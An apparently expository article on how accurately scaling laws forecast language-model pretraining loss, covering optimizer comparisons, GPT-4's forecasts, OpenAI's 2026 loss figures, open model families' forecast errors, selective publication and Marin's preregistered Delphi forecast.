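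Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked these claims for ten alternatives to AdamW. They used models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. Their main concern was fair tuning, so in six settings they adjusted every optimizer's hyperparameters one at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In six more settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. They then fitted a formula to the best values to set the hyperparameters for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

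To measure speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens at each model size. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, and divided that by the number the other optimizer had used. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would need 40% more data.

No alternative to AdamW came close to a speedup of 2. The best reached about 1.4 at 130 million parameters and about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million. At 1.2 billion, where only a few optimizers were tested, Muon's speedup was about 1.1. Its average score on a set of benchmarks was 66.98%, no better than AdamW's 67.15%. Since optimizers like Muon can add up to 10% to the computation in each step, a speedup this small might not shorten training time at all.

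Many of the earlier claims came from weak baselines. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. The ranking of optimizers also depended on the amount of data. Muon did best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but an optimizer called Soap overtook it with more data, including on a 300-million-parameter model at 16 times the Chinchilla amount.

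Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws for AdamW and Muon to 16 runs. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, the laws predict a slightly higher final loss for Muon than for AdamW. This forecast depends on small differences in loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, a 10% saving in tokens corresponds to a difference of only about 0.01 in loss, according to the data term in Krajewski and colleagues' formula for dense models. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted hyperparameters with a full search at that size only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the predicted settings for Muon were slightly worse, part of its decline relative to AdamW would come from tuning.

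*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports that explanation. It reports a steady speedup over AdamW of about 1.4 for Muon, Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The gain depends on how the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) change with model size. With a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters, similar to the decline Wen and colleagues saw. However, the study tuned each optimizer extensively only at 190 million parameters, so its AdamW baseline could also have been poorly tuned at the largest size. Poor hyperparameter scaling also doesn't easily explain the drop from 1.4 to 1.3 in Wen and colleagues' results, because they tuned those smaller models directly.

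Estimates of Muon's advantage still differed in 2026. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a fitted comparison in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW, but also cites work in which such gains vanished when hyperparameters were scaled poorly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of only about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, a modified version that directly controls the size of the parameter matrices, kept a speedup of 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training.

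The follow-up also compared MuonH with AdamW at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, close to the model size and data ratio of the earlier forecast. MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower. At 1.2 billion parameters, a difference about a quarter as large had corresponded to a 10% saving in tokens. MuonH is a different algorithm from ordinary Muon, so this result doesn't refute the earlier forecast. The researchers chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so some of the gap may again come from tuning.

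## GPT-4 and the forecasts of closed developers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had forecast the model's final loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute. By comparison, the extrapolation from the 2020 laws to GPT-3 covered a factor of about 270. OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI is a closed developer, meaning it keeps most details of its training runs secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat either forecast.

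### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where c is the floor and b is negative. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that these models used "at most 10,000x less compute", which taken literally would describe the smallest of them. The wording in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, is clearer: the smaller models used 10,000 times less. The extrapolation factor was therefore about 10,000.

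The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If that is right, the largest run in the fit took about 2 × 10²¹, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute and about enough to train a dense model with 4 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. The early part of the run's loss curve would have narrowed the range of likely outcomes. The test data came from OpenAI's large internal codebase, which was not in the training set. This avoids the overlap between training and test data that was a concern with Chinchilla, but the forecast covers only loss on code written at one company.

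A close match this far beyond the fitted runs would be impressive. The made-up model family in the first section had only two small runs to fit, and its curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.9 are about 6% apart when extended by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI presumably had more than two runs to fit, but it still needed a good estimate of how the curve flattens.

It was impractical for OpenAI to tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error, so it wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. The forecast gave it a way to check the large run, because a loss well above the curve would have suggested that something was broken.

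### The coding forecast

Loss on code doesn't show whether a model can write a working program. For that, OpenAI turned to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model writes many answers to each problem, and its pass rate is the share of answers that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI fitted the law

−E_P[log(pass rate at compute C)] = α·C^(−k)

where E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero when every answer passes and grows as answers fail.

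Averaging logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than an ordinary average. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1%. If the second pass rate doubles to 2%, the ordinary average rises only from 45.5% to 46%, but the quantity in the law falls from 2.36 to 2.01. The measure can therefore show progress in small models whose accuracy has barely changed.

The logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined, and estimating a pass rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of answers. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once in many attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets by the smaller models' performance. The models in the fit used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation factor was 1,000 instead of 10,000.

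OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished, using only information available before it began. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots only the third-easiest bucket, which contains 23 problems according to the plot's title. OpenAI called the prediction for that bucket "very accurate" and wrote that predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not say by how much or why.

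One possible reason is that the law has no floor, so it forecasts that pass rates will approach 100%. A badly worded problem or a faulty test would prevent that, and the effect would show up first on easy problems, where models have few other reasons to fail. The measure also magnifies small shortfalls on these problems. If the law predicts a pass rate of 99% and the model reaches 97%, the quantity the law predicts is three times its forecast value.

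The result is narrower than a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score. That score was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the previous model, and it counts all the problems equally, including the 15 that OpenAI left out. Someone who saw all six predictions in 2022 could not have calculated the 67% without also guessing how GPT-4 would do on the hardest problems.

OpenAI also cited a task called Hindsight Neglect as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds, when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

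### What outsiders cannot check

Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. As a result, outsiders cannot check:

- how many runs OpenAI trained for the fits, and whether it left any out
- the fitted constants, including the floor
- the error of the loss forecast, for which OpenAI gives no figure
- the compute of any run, because the plots show it only as a fraction of GPT-4's
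- the loss itself, because the test data is private
- whether OpenAI made other forecasts that failed.

The missing error matters because a small error in loss can be equivalent to a large difference in compute. OpenAI later gave GPT-4's loss on code as about 0.91, though probably on different data from the 2023 test. If the floor were 0.5 and the exponent were Chinchilla's 0.178, a 1% error in that loss would be equivalent to about 13% of the compute. With a floor of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.1, it would be equivalent to about 50%. Either difference would be hard to see on a plot that covers at least four orders of magnitude of compute.

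The most serious problem is that OpenAI wrote that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and readers can't tell how many it tried to predict. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a trial run of a rebuilt system, and had found and fixed some bugs. It called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. This suggests that any earlier forecasts were less accurate, and a reader who sees only the GPT-4 result will overestimate how often such forecasts succeed.

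Even so, the loss forecast is probably sound. OpenAI committed to a single number for a single run and used a standard formula. Open developers have since published similar forecasts that outsiders can check, and Marin published its forecast before training. The HumanEval result is weaker evidence because OpenAI chose the measure, the problems and the bucket to plot. OpenAI said in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs began, and that it hoped other developers would do the same.

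### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before the release, an independent forecaster published predictions for GPT-4 based on public information. The main chain of reasoning had three steps:

1. From guesses about the number of chips and the length of training, the forecaster estimated GPT-4's compute at 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. Published scaling laws turned this into a loss of 1.87.
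3. A straight line relating loss to MMLU scores in earlier models turned the loss into a forecast of 79.4% on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla scored 67.6%.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and the forecast was 79.4%. In a retrospective after the release, the forecaster put the error at 8.1% of the true score and called this fairly accurate. A reader objected that scores near 100% should be judged by the errors that remain. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the 13.6% it actually got wrong. The objection is right, because dividing by the whole score makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, just as dividing by the total loss does for a loss forecast. The forecaster predicted a gain of 4.2 points over the previous record of 75.2%, and the actual gain was 11.2 points.

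Much of the miss may come from the first step, estimating GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate is about four times the forecaster's. At Epoch AI's figure, a Chinchilla-type curve gives a loss of about 1.83 instead of 1.87, and small decreases in loss were bringing large gains in MMLU scores. Outsiders who forecast a closed model have to guess the inputs to the scaling law, so even a perfect law would not have made this forecast accurate.

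The retrospective could not test the loss forecast properly. The forecaster inferred a loss of 1.85 for GPT-4 by working backwards from its MMLU score, so the agreement with 1.87 is partly circular. The forecaster also read a loss of about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's plot and converted it to 1.73 nats, but a bit is about 0.69 nats, so the correct figure is 0.83. Neither figure is comparable with 1.87, because the plot shows loss on code, which is much more predictable than ordinary text.

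Still, the forecaster published this forecast before the result and reported its errors as numbers, while OpenAI did neither with its own. The forecaster concluded that scaling laws can predict general performance in the short term, but conceded that many of the detailed predictions were wrong, even for a model only one generation ahead.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model, in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, and some took it as a sign that scaling had stopped working. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

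This does not show that GPT-4.5 missed a loss forecast. Developers forecast a model's loss from smaller models trained by the same recipe, whereas users compare the model with other products they can buy. By early 2025, developers were improving their products in ways that pretraining loss does not measure, mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A competitor could therefore overtake GPT-4.5 on coding even if GPT-4.5's loss matched the forecast exactly.

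Users may also expect more improvement than the scaling curve implies. With Chinchilla's exponent, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the excess loss. The forecast can be right even if people don't notice that improvement in conversation or think it worth a higher price. The same distinction applies to xAI's Grok 4, which the publication Transformer described as pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, but not markedly better than smaller rivals.

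Readers can tell that a forecast missed only by comparing it with the final loss. OpenAI has since published a plot that includes GPT-4.5's loss, but the plot has no forecast.

### The 2026 loss figures

That plot appeared in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November 2026. Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into a product. The test data is again the company's internal code, a fixed snapshot according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

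The last column below assumes natural logarithms. It also includes a Microsoft model tested on the same data.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

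These figures are outcomes without matching forecasts. They can't confirm the 2023 forecast either, because GPT-4's 0.91 was measured on what Pachocki calls the "current main evaluation dataset" and doesn't match the loss of about 0.83 nats read from the earlier plot.

The figures also don't lie on a single scaling curve, because OpenAI changed its recipe repeatedly over these years. The plot shows a steep improvement in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Without knowing how much compute each run used, outsiders can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

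The flat part of the plot is equally hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But Transformer cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI was not increasing pretraining compute, the flat stretch does not show whether more compute would have lowered the loss.

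The shape of the plot may also be partly an artifact of measurement, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. He also mentions a more specific worry, that OpenAI switched tokenizers after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96, an increase of more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such an error would hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2025, but it would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

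Microsoft's figure avoids the tokenizer problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said that its model, MAI-Base-2, uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and that OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use the test data. He placed MAI-Base-2 close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion per token. The two companies' results are comparable because they come from the same test, but Suleyman did not say what loss Microsoft had expected.

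Other developers would need a unit other than loss per token, and Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the text. Hindustan Times noted that no figures from other companies were available when Pachocki's post appeared. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures, though he acknowledged that securities law could make this risky for Anthropic until 14 December because it had recently sold shares to the public.

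Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI systems better. To stay within such a limit, a developer would need to forecast loss accurately before starting a large run, or stop the run when it reached the limit.

The limit would also have to be set without knowing which capabilities lie beyond it. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular capabilities would appear at particular losses. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. As Mowshowitz argues, the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because many things improved over the same period. One of them was reasoning, which Pachocki says greatly increases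 what a model can do without lowering its loss.

Pachocki publicly forecast, in advance, "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. But he says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He gives no date and no measure of what would be transformative, so almost any notable new ability in that range could count as a success. He also says that the floor for the loss on this data is unknown, and that smaller reductions in loss should bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 reduced the total loss by 16%, but it reduced the loss above the floor by 37% if the floor is 0.5, and by 58% if it is 0.65.

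## Loss forecasts in the reports of open model families

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often report figures that OpenAI withheld for GPT-4, such as the loss and compute of each run. Readers can use these figures to check a forecast's error and how far it extended beyond the runs it was fitted on. The best-documented of these forecasts were off by 0.5% to 0.7%. Researchers who test scaling laws across many model families or runs have often found errors several times as large. Part of the difference probably comes from which forecasts developers choose to publish.

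### Cerebras-GPT

*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, which a team at the chip company Cerebras trained on the Pile at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The team fitted a curve to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and used it to estimate the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was within 0.5% of the estimate.

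The extrapolation was short, covering only a factor of 3.7 in compute, from 6.3 × 10²¹ operations for the second-largest model to 2.3 × 10²² for the largest. Loss fell from 1.704 to 1.572 between them, so a forecast of no improvement would have been off by about 8%. The actual forecast's error was much smaller, at most about 6% of the improvement.

The paper also gives a fitted curve for the whole family:

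L(C) = (C / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

The fitted constants make it possible to convert an error in loss into an equivalent amount of compute, which was impossible for GPT-4. At the size of the largest model, a 0.5% error in loss is equivalent to about 10% of the compute, and a 4% error to a factor of about 2.2. The constants don't carry over to other data, though. Both published estimates of Chinchilla's loss floor are higher than the loss Cerebras-GPT reached on the Pile.

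A forecast error much below 0.5% would have required some luck, because the models' losses scattered around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 0.66%, and runs that differed only in their random seeds varied by about 0.35%. The 2.7-billion-parameter model had a much lower loss than the curve predicted, which Dey and colleagues attribute to a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

They tried to reduce the scatter with maximal update parameterization (µP), which adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates as a model gets wider so that settings tuned on a small model can be reused on a large one. Five µP models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, had a scatter of only 0.04%. That is far below the variation between random seeds, so a sixth model would probably have landed further from the trend. The series did not include a 13-billion-parameter model, so it did not test whether µP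 would have improved the forecast at that size.

Dey and colleagues don't say when they made their estimate, so it can't count as an advance forecast. But they released the models and code, and Pythia, another open family, provides a rough check on the curve. The largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters and was also trained on the Pile, had a loss 0.3% above the curve.

### Small models trained for longer

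Cerebras-GPT kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Developers often train small models for much longer than that, so they need a forecast that holds when the ratio changes. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* tests one on 104 models, using three training datasets and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. The formula is

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

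where M is the number of tokens per parameter. Changing M raises or lowers the excess loss by a constant factor but leaves the exponent η alone. On a plot with logarithmic axes, models with different ratios therefore follow parallel lines.

The researchers fitted this formula to just five runs. Four were models with 11 to 411 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the smallest model again at 320. They then predicted the loss of two much larger runs:

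- a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter
- a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

Both predictions were off by 0.7%. The paper describes the fit as taking 300 times less compute than the target, counting all five small runs together. Measured against the largest small run alone, the extrapolation factors are about 370 and 280.

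This result is remarkable because the researchers fitted the formula's four numbers to five data points, and only one of the five contained any information about longer training. However, they chose the small models carefully. They trained 435 models and kept those with the lowest loss for their compute. They then removed a group that did better than the trend, because they suspected these models had benefited from taking more training steps. From the rest, they picked four that followed the overall trend, and checked that this trend also predicted the loss of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

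They therefore already had evidence that the four designs extrapolated well at 20 tokens per parameter, although on a different data mix. The 900-billion-token run is the more independent test because they did no further tuning for other ratios.

The paper also reports that models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the formula's trend. For models trained on filtered English web text, the forecasts were often far off on code but stayed accurate on German text.

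The same study forecast average error on 17 benchmark tasks, using a second curve that converts loss into task error. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for the larger model and 3.6% for the smaller one. The 0.05% figure was partly luck, since the equivalent forecasts on the other two training datasets were off by 0.14% and 2.94%. It also depended on including a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, without which the forecast was off by 10.64%.

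### Later reports

In *Predictable Scale*, a study led by the Chinese developer StepFun, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and proposed a formula for loss called Farseer. Both the size of its data term and that term's exponent depend on the number of parameters, and it has nine fitted numbers, compared with five in the Chinchilla formula. They fitted Farseer to a grid of smaller runs and predicted the loss of six others, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, which they describe as more than ten times beyond the largest scale in the fit. The error was 0.47% for that model and averaged 0.50% over all six, compared with an average of 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

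Their forecasts were also more accurate when the fit included models closer in size to the one being predicted. Fitting only models with up to 1.9 billion parameters gave an error of 0.60% at 6.4 billion, while including models of up to 5.4 billion reduced it to 0.06%.

Inclusion AI used scaling laws in developing Ling 2.0, a family of mixture-of-experts models. The largest, Ling-1T, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 51 billion for each token. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a "wind tunnel" for testing new designs, made up of five standardised runs with models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The Ling team reported that this procedure predicts final training loss to within 0.01, and that they extrapolated the findings by a factor of 100 to guide the design of Ling-1T.

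The 0.01 error is for the wind-tunnel procedure, not for a forecast of Ling-1T. It is about as large as some of the differences a designer cares about, such as Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The procedure may still rank two designs this close correctly if its prediction errors for both are similar, because the errors then cancel.

The extrapolation was much longer for the learning rate and batch size. The team fitted the best values on runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Ling-1T took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for its main 20 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times as many, by the approximation C = 6ND with N as the active parameters. These settings worked well enough to train the model, but there was no second run at that size to test whether they were close to the best.

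The team also used over 300 models to fit a law for how much compute the sparse design saves. The law predicted that a dense model would need more than seven times as much compute to match a sparse one. Part of the team's evidence that this held is that the smallest Ling 2.0 model, which uses 1.4 billion parameters per token, performs at least as well as dense models with under 10 billion. Those dense models had different training data, so this is a much looser test than comparing losses.

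Other developers publish a plot or a general claim of success. *MiniLingua* (2025) plots the predicted and actual training loss of a small, 1-billion-parameter model for European languages. Its developers called the two consistent, but acknowledged that more fitting runs with more compute could make the prediction more accurate.

A forecast described as "consistent" can still have quite large errors. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law for models that may see the same training data many times, then tests it on models 2 to 20 times larger than those in the fit, with up to 64 passes over the data. The typical error was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8%, up from 0.048 on the runs in the fit. The paper concludes that the law "transfers cleanly" to larger models. On the Cerebras-GPT curve, an 8% error at the largest model would correspond to a factor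 of about 4.5 in compute. Repeated data is harder to model than fresh data, but this error is still too large for most planning.

The table lists the forecasts that have both a larger target and a numerical error.

| Study | Models in the fit | Target | Extrapolation factor | Error in loss | Made before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | 111M–6.7B | 13B | 3.7 | 0.5% | Not stated |
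| *Language models scale reliably* | 11M–411M | 1.4B, 900B tokens | about 370 | 0.7% | No, held-out test |
| *Language models scale reliably* | 11M–411M | 6.9B, 138B tokens | about 280 | 0.7% | No, held-out test |
| Li and colleagues | 100M–6.4B | 25.1B | over 10 | 0.47% | No, held-out test |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | smaller models | 2–20 times larger | 2–20 in parameters | about 8% | No, held-out test |

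None of these predictions was clearly made in advance. The errors don't consistently rise with the extrapolation factor, because the studies differ in their data, formulas and the care taken in tuning.

### Tests on many models at once

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* measured typical error more systematically. It collected results from more than 40 model families and applied one procedure to each family with enough models, which was to leave out the largest size, fit the Chinchilla formula to the others and predict the loss of the largest. The best error was typically 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one.

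The researchers regard a 4% error as close to the best anyone should expect, partly because reported differences between random seeds reach 3.5%. This seems too pessimistic for a carefully planned model family. Dey and colleagues found only a tenth as much variation between seeds, and several of the studies above achieved errors well under 1%.

The errors were larger partly because many of the families were not designed for fitting scaling laws. A single unusual model can also distort the curve, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did. The procedure used losses from partway through training as well as final losses. This usually helped, but the earliest losses were misleading. Leaving out losses from the first 10 billion tokens of each run reduced the error for Pythia and for OPT, Meta's 2022 family, from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

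The researchers also tested a shortcut in which they borrowed the constants for model size from another family and estimated the rest from a single model size. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one to within 1%. For OPT, the error in predicting the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when starting from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

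Even within a family, loss forecasts can fail if the models are not built consistently. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025), researchers chose the shape of each small model at random, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide. The Chinchilla formula then missed the loss of 1-billion-parameter models by 11.8% to 13.4%, while a formula that included shape was within 0.72%.

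Videau and colleagues tested loss formulas on the public runs from the Farseer study. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. Their own formula, Skaling, predicted the loss of these 112 runs with an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula. The gap was widest between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, where the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.47%, even though this range includes the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommended.

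They also tested a simpler method, which they attribute to the 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek predicted large runs from much smaller ones. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, the method fits a separate curve of loss against compute that levels off at a minimum loss. Its average error was 0.99%. Near the compute-optimal ratio, its error was 0.77%, slightly lower than Skaling's 0.88%, so a developer who has already chosen a ratio may gain little from a more elaborate formula. These errors were measured on StepFun's runs and do not show how accurate DeepSeek's own forecasts were.

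Skaling's advantage depends heavily on which runs are tested. The table below compares average errors on the 112 high-compute runs with those on seven others beyond the fitted range in both model size and data. For the last column, Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas only to small models and short runs, using about a tenth of the compute.

| Formula | 112 expensive runs | Seven furthest runs | Seven furthest runs, cheaper fit |
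|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 2.46% | 9.82% |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 2.43% | 2.37% |
| Skaling | 0.60% | 2.31% | 1.51% |

On the seven furthest runs, the three formulas did about equally well with the full fit. Skaling did better with the fit that used less compute than with the full one, which suggests that choosing the right small runs can matter more than adding more. The fitted loss floor was 0.45 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 for Skaling. Videau and colleagues don't take Skaling's value to mean that the true floor is near zero, because none of the runs was large enough to show the loss levelling off.

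A good fit within the tested range was a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss within that range, but its error was three times as large on the runs furthest outside it.

Li and colleagues reported an average error of 0.50% for their Farseer formula on six large or off-grid runs, but Videau and colleagues got 2.43% on the seven furthest runs from the same study. The two sets of runs may not match exactly, but a nearly fivefold difference is hard to attribute to that alone. Videau and colleagues tried several fitting methods, including StepFun's own, and could not do much better. They suggest that a formula with nine fitted numbers may be hard to fit. If so, part of its published accuracy depends on fitting skill that other users may lack.

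### Which forecasts developers publish

Published forecast errors are probably smaller than typical ones. Developers have a good reason to publish a successful forecast, because it makes their training recipe look reliable. If a forecast fails, they can leave out the plot, retune the model and train it again, or look for a formula that fits better.

Selective publication could make loss forecasts look much more accurate than they are. Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, and that developers publish only forecasts that land within 1% of the actual loss. They would publish 38% of their forecasts, and these would have an average absolute error of about 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for all forecasts.

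The actual errors follow a somewhat similar pattern, at 0.5% to 0.7% in the best reports and 4% in the survey of many families. This gap doesn't prove selective reporting, because developers who plan a series of runs for forecasting should get better results anyway than outsiders who fit curves to whatever models are available. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to small models, and attribute their own better results to rigorous tuning. Better tuning and selective reporting probably both contribute to the gap, but the published reports don't show how much each matters.

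Selection can also happen within a study, when researchers choose which small runs to keep, which formula to favour and which result to put in the abstract. A new formula tends to do best in the paper that introduces it, as both Farseer and Skaling did. The 4% figure from the survey of many families leaves out any runs that developers abandoned.

Releasing every run helps because it lets others try different fits. Videau and colleagues could test the Farseer formula only because Li and colleagues had released their data. It also helps to print each prediction beside the measured loss, as *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) does for three larger runs. But neither practice reveals a forecast that the developer made and then dropped. The developer has to publish the forecast before training begins, as Marin has done, for others to know about it.

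## Marin's forecasts published before training

Marin is an open research project that publishes its forecast for a large run before the result is known, along with the code, the data recipe and live training logs. Outsiders can therefore score each forecast themselves. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Its main forecasts so far are for a dense model with 25 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models with 129 billion and 535 billion.

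### Delphi

Delphi is a family of dense models that Marin trained to test how far ahead it could forecast. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model design, the models built with it, and a scaling law that predicts the loss of larger models from smaller ones. Marin fitted the law to runs with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, with models of several sizes at each budget, as in the second of the Chinchilla study's three methods. It then preregistered a forecast of the final loss for a run with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, which took about 10²³ operations. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result.

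The extrapolation factor is about 330, which Marin rounds to 300. Together, the small runs used more than 1/330 of the target's compute. If Marin trained six models at the top budget, for example, those six alone would have used about a fiftieth of it.

The recipe has to change many settings as models grow, while keeping every model about equally well tuned. The table compares one of the runs at the largest fitted budget with the target run. The last three rows are calculated from Marin's published figures for each model.

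| | Run at 3 × 10²⁰ | Target run at 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 25.0 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.0 billion | 628 billion |
| Training steps | 53,131 | 74,883 |
| Width divided by number of layers | 101 | 105 |
| Passages of 4,096 tokens per batch | 32 | 2,048 |
| Learning-rate factor for training length | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The target run used 90 times as much data but took only 1.4 times as many steps, because its batches were 64 times as large. The shape of the model hardly changed, which matters because loss forecasts were off by more than 10% in the study whose small models had randomly chosen shapes.

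Marin set the learning rate with a rule in the style of Complete(d)P, a relative of the µP method that Cerebras tested. The rule starts from values tuned for a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and multiplies them by (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This correction alone makes the target run's learning rate about a quarter of the rate for the smaller run in the table. Each run also has its own schedule, which raises the learning rate over the first 10% of training and lowers it to zero over the last 20%. Every loss in the fit therefore comes from a finished run, which avoids the mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed for the 2020 rule on model size.

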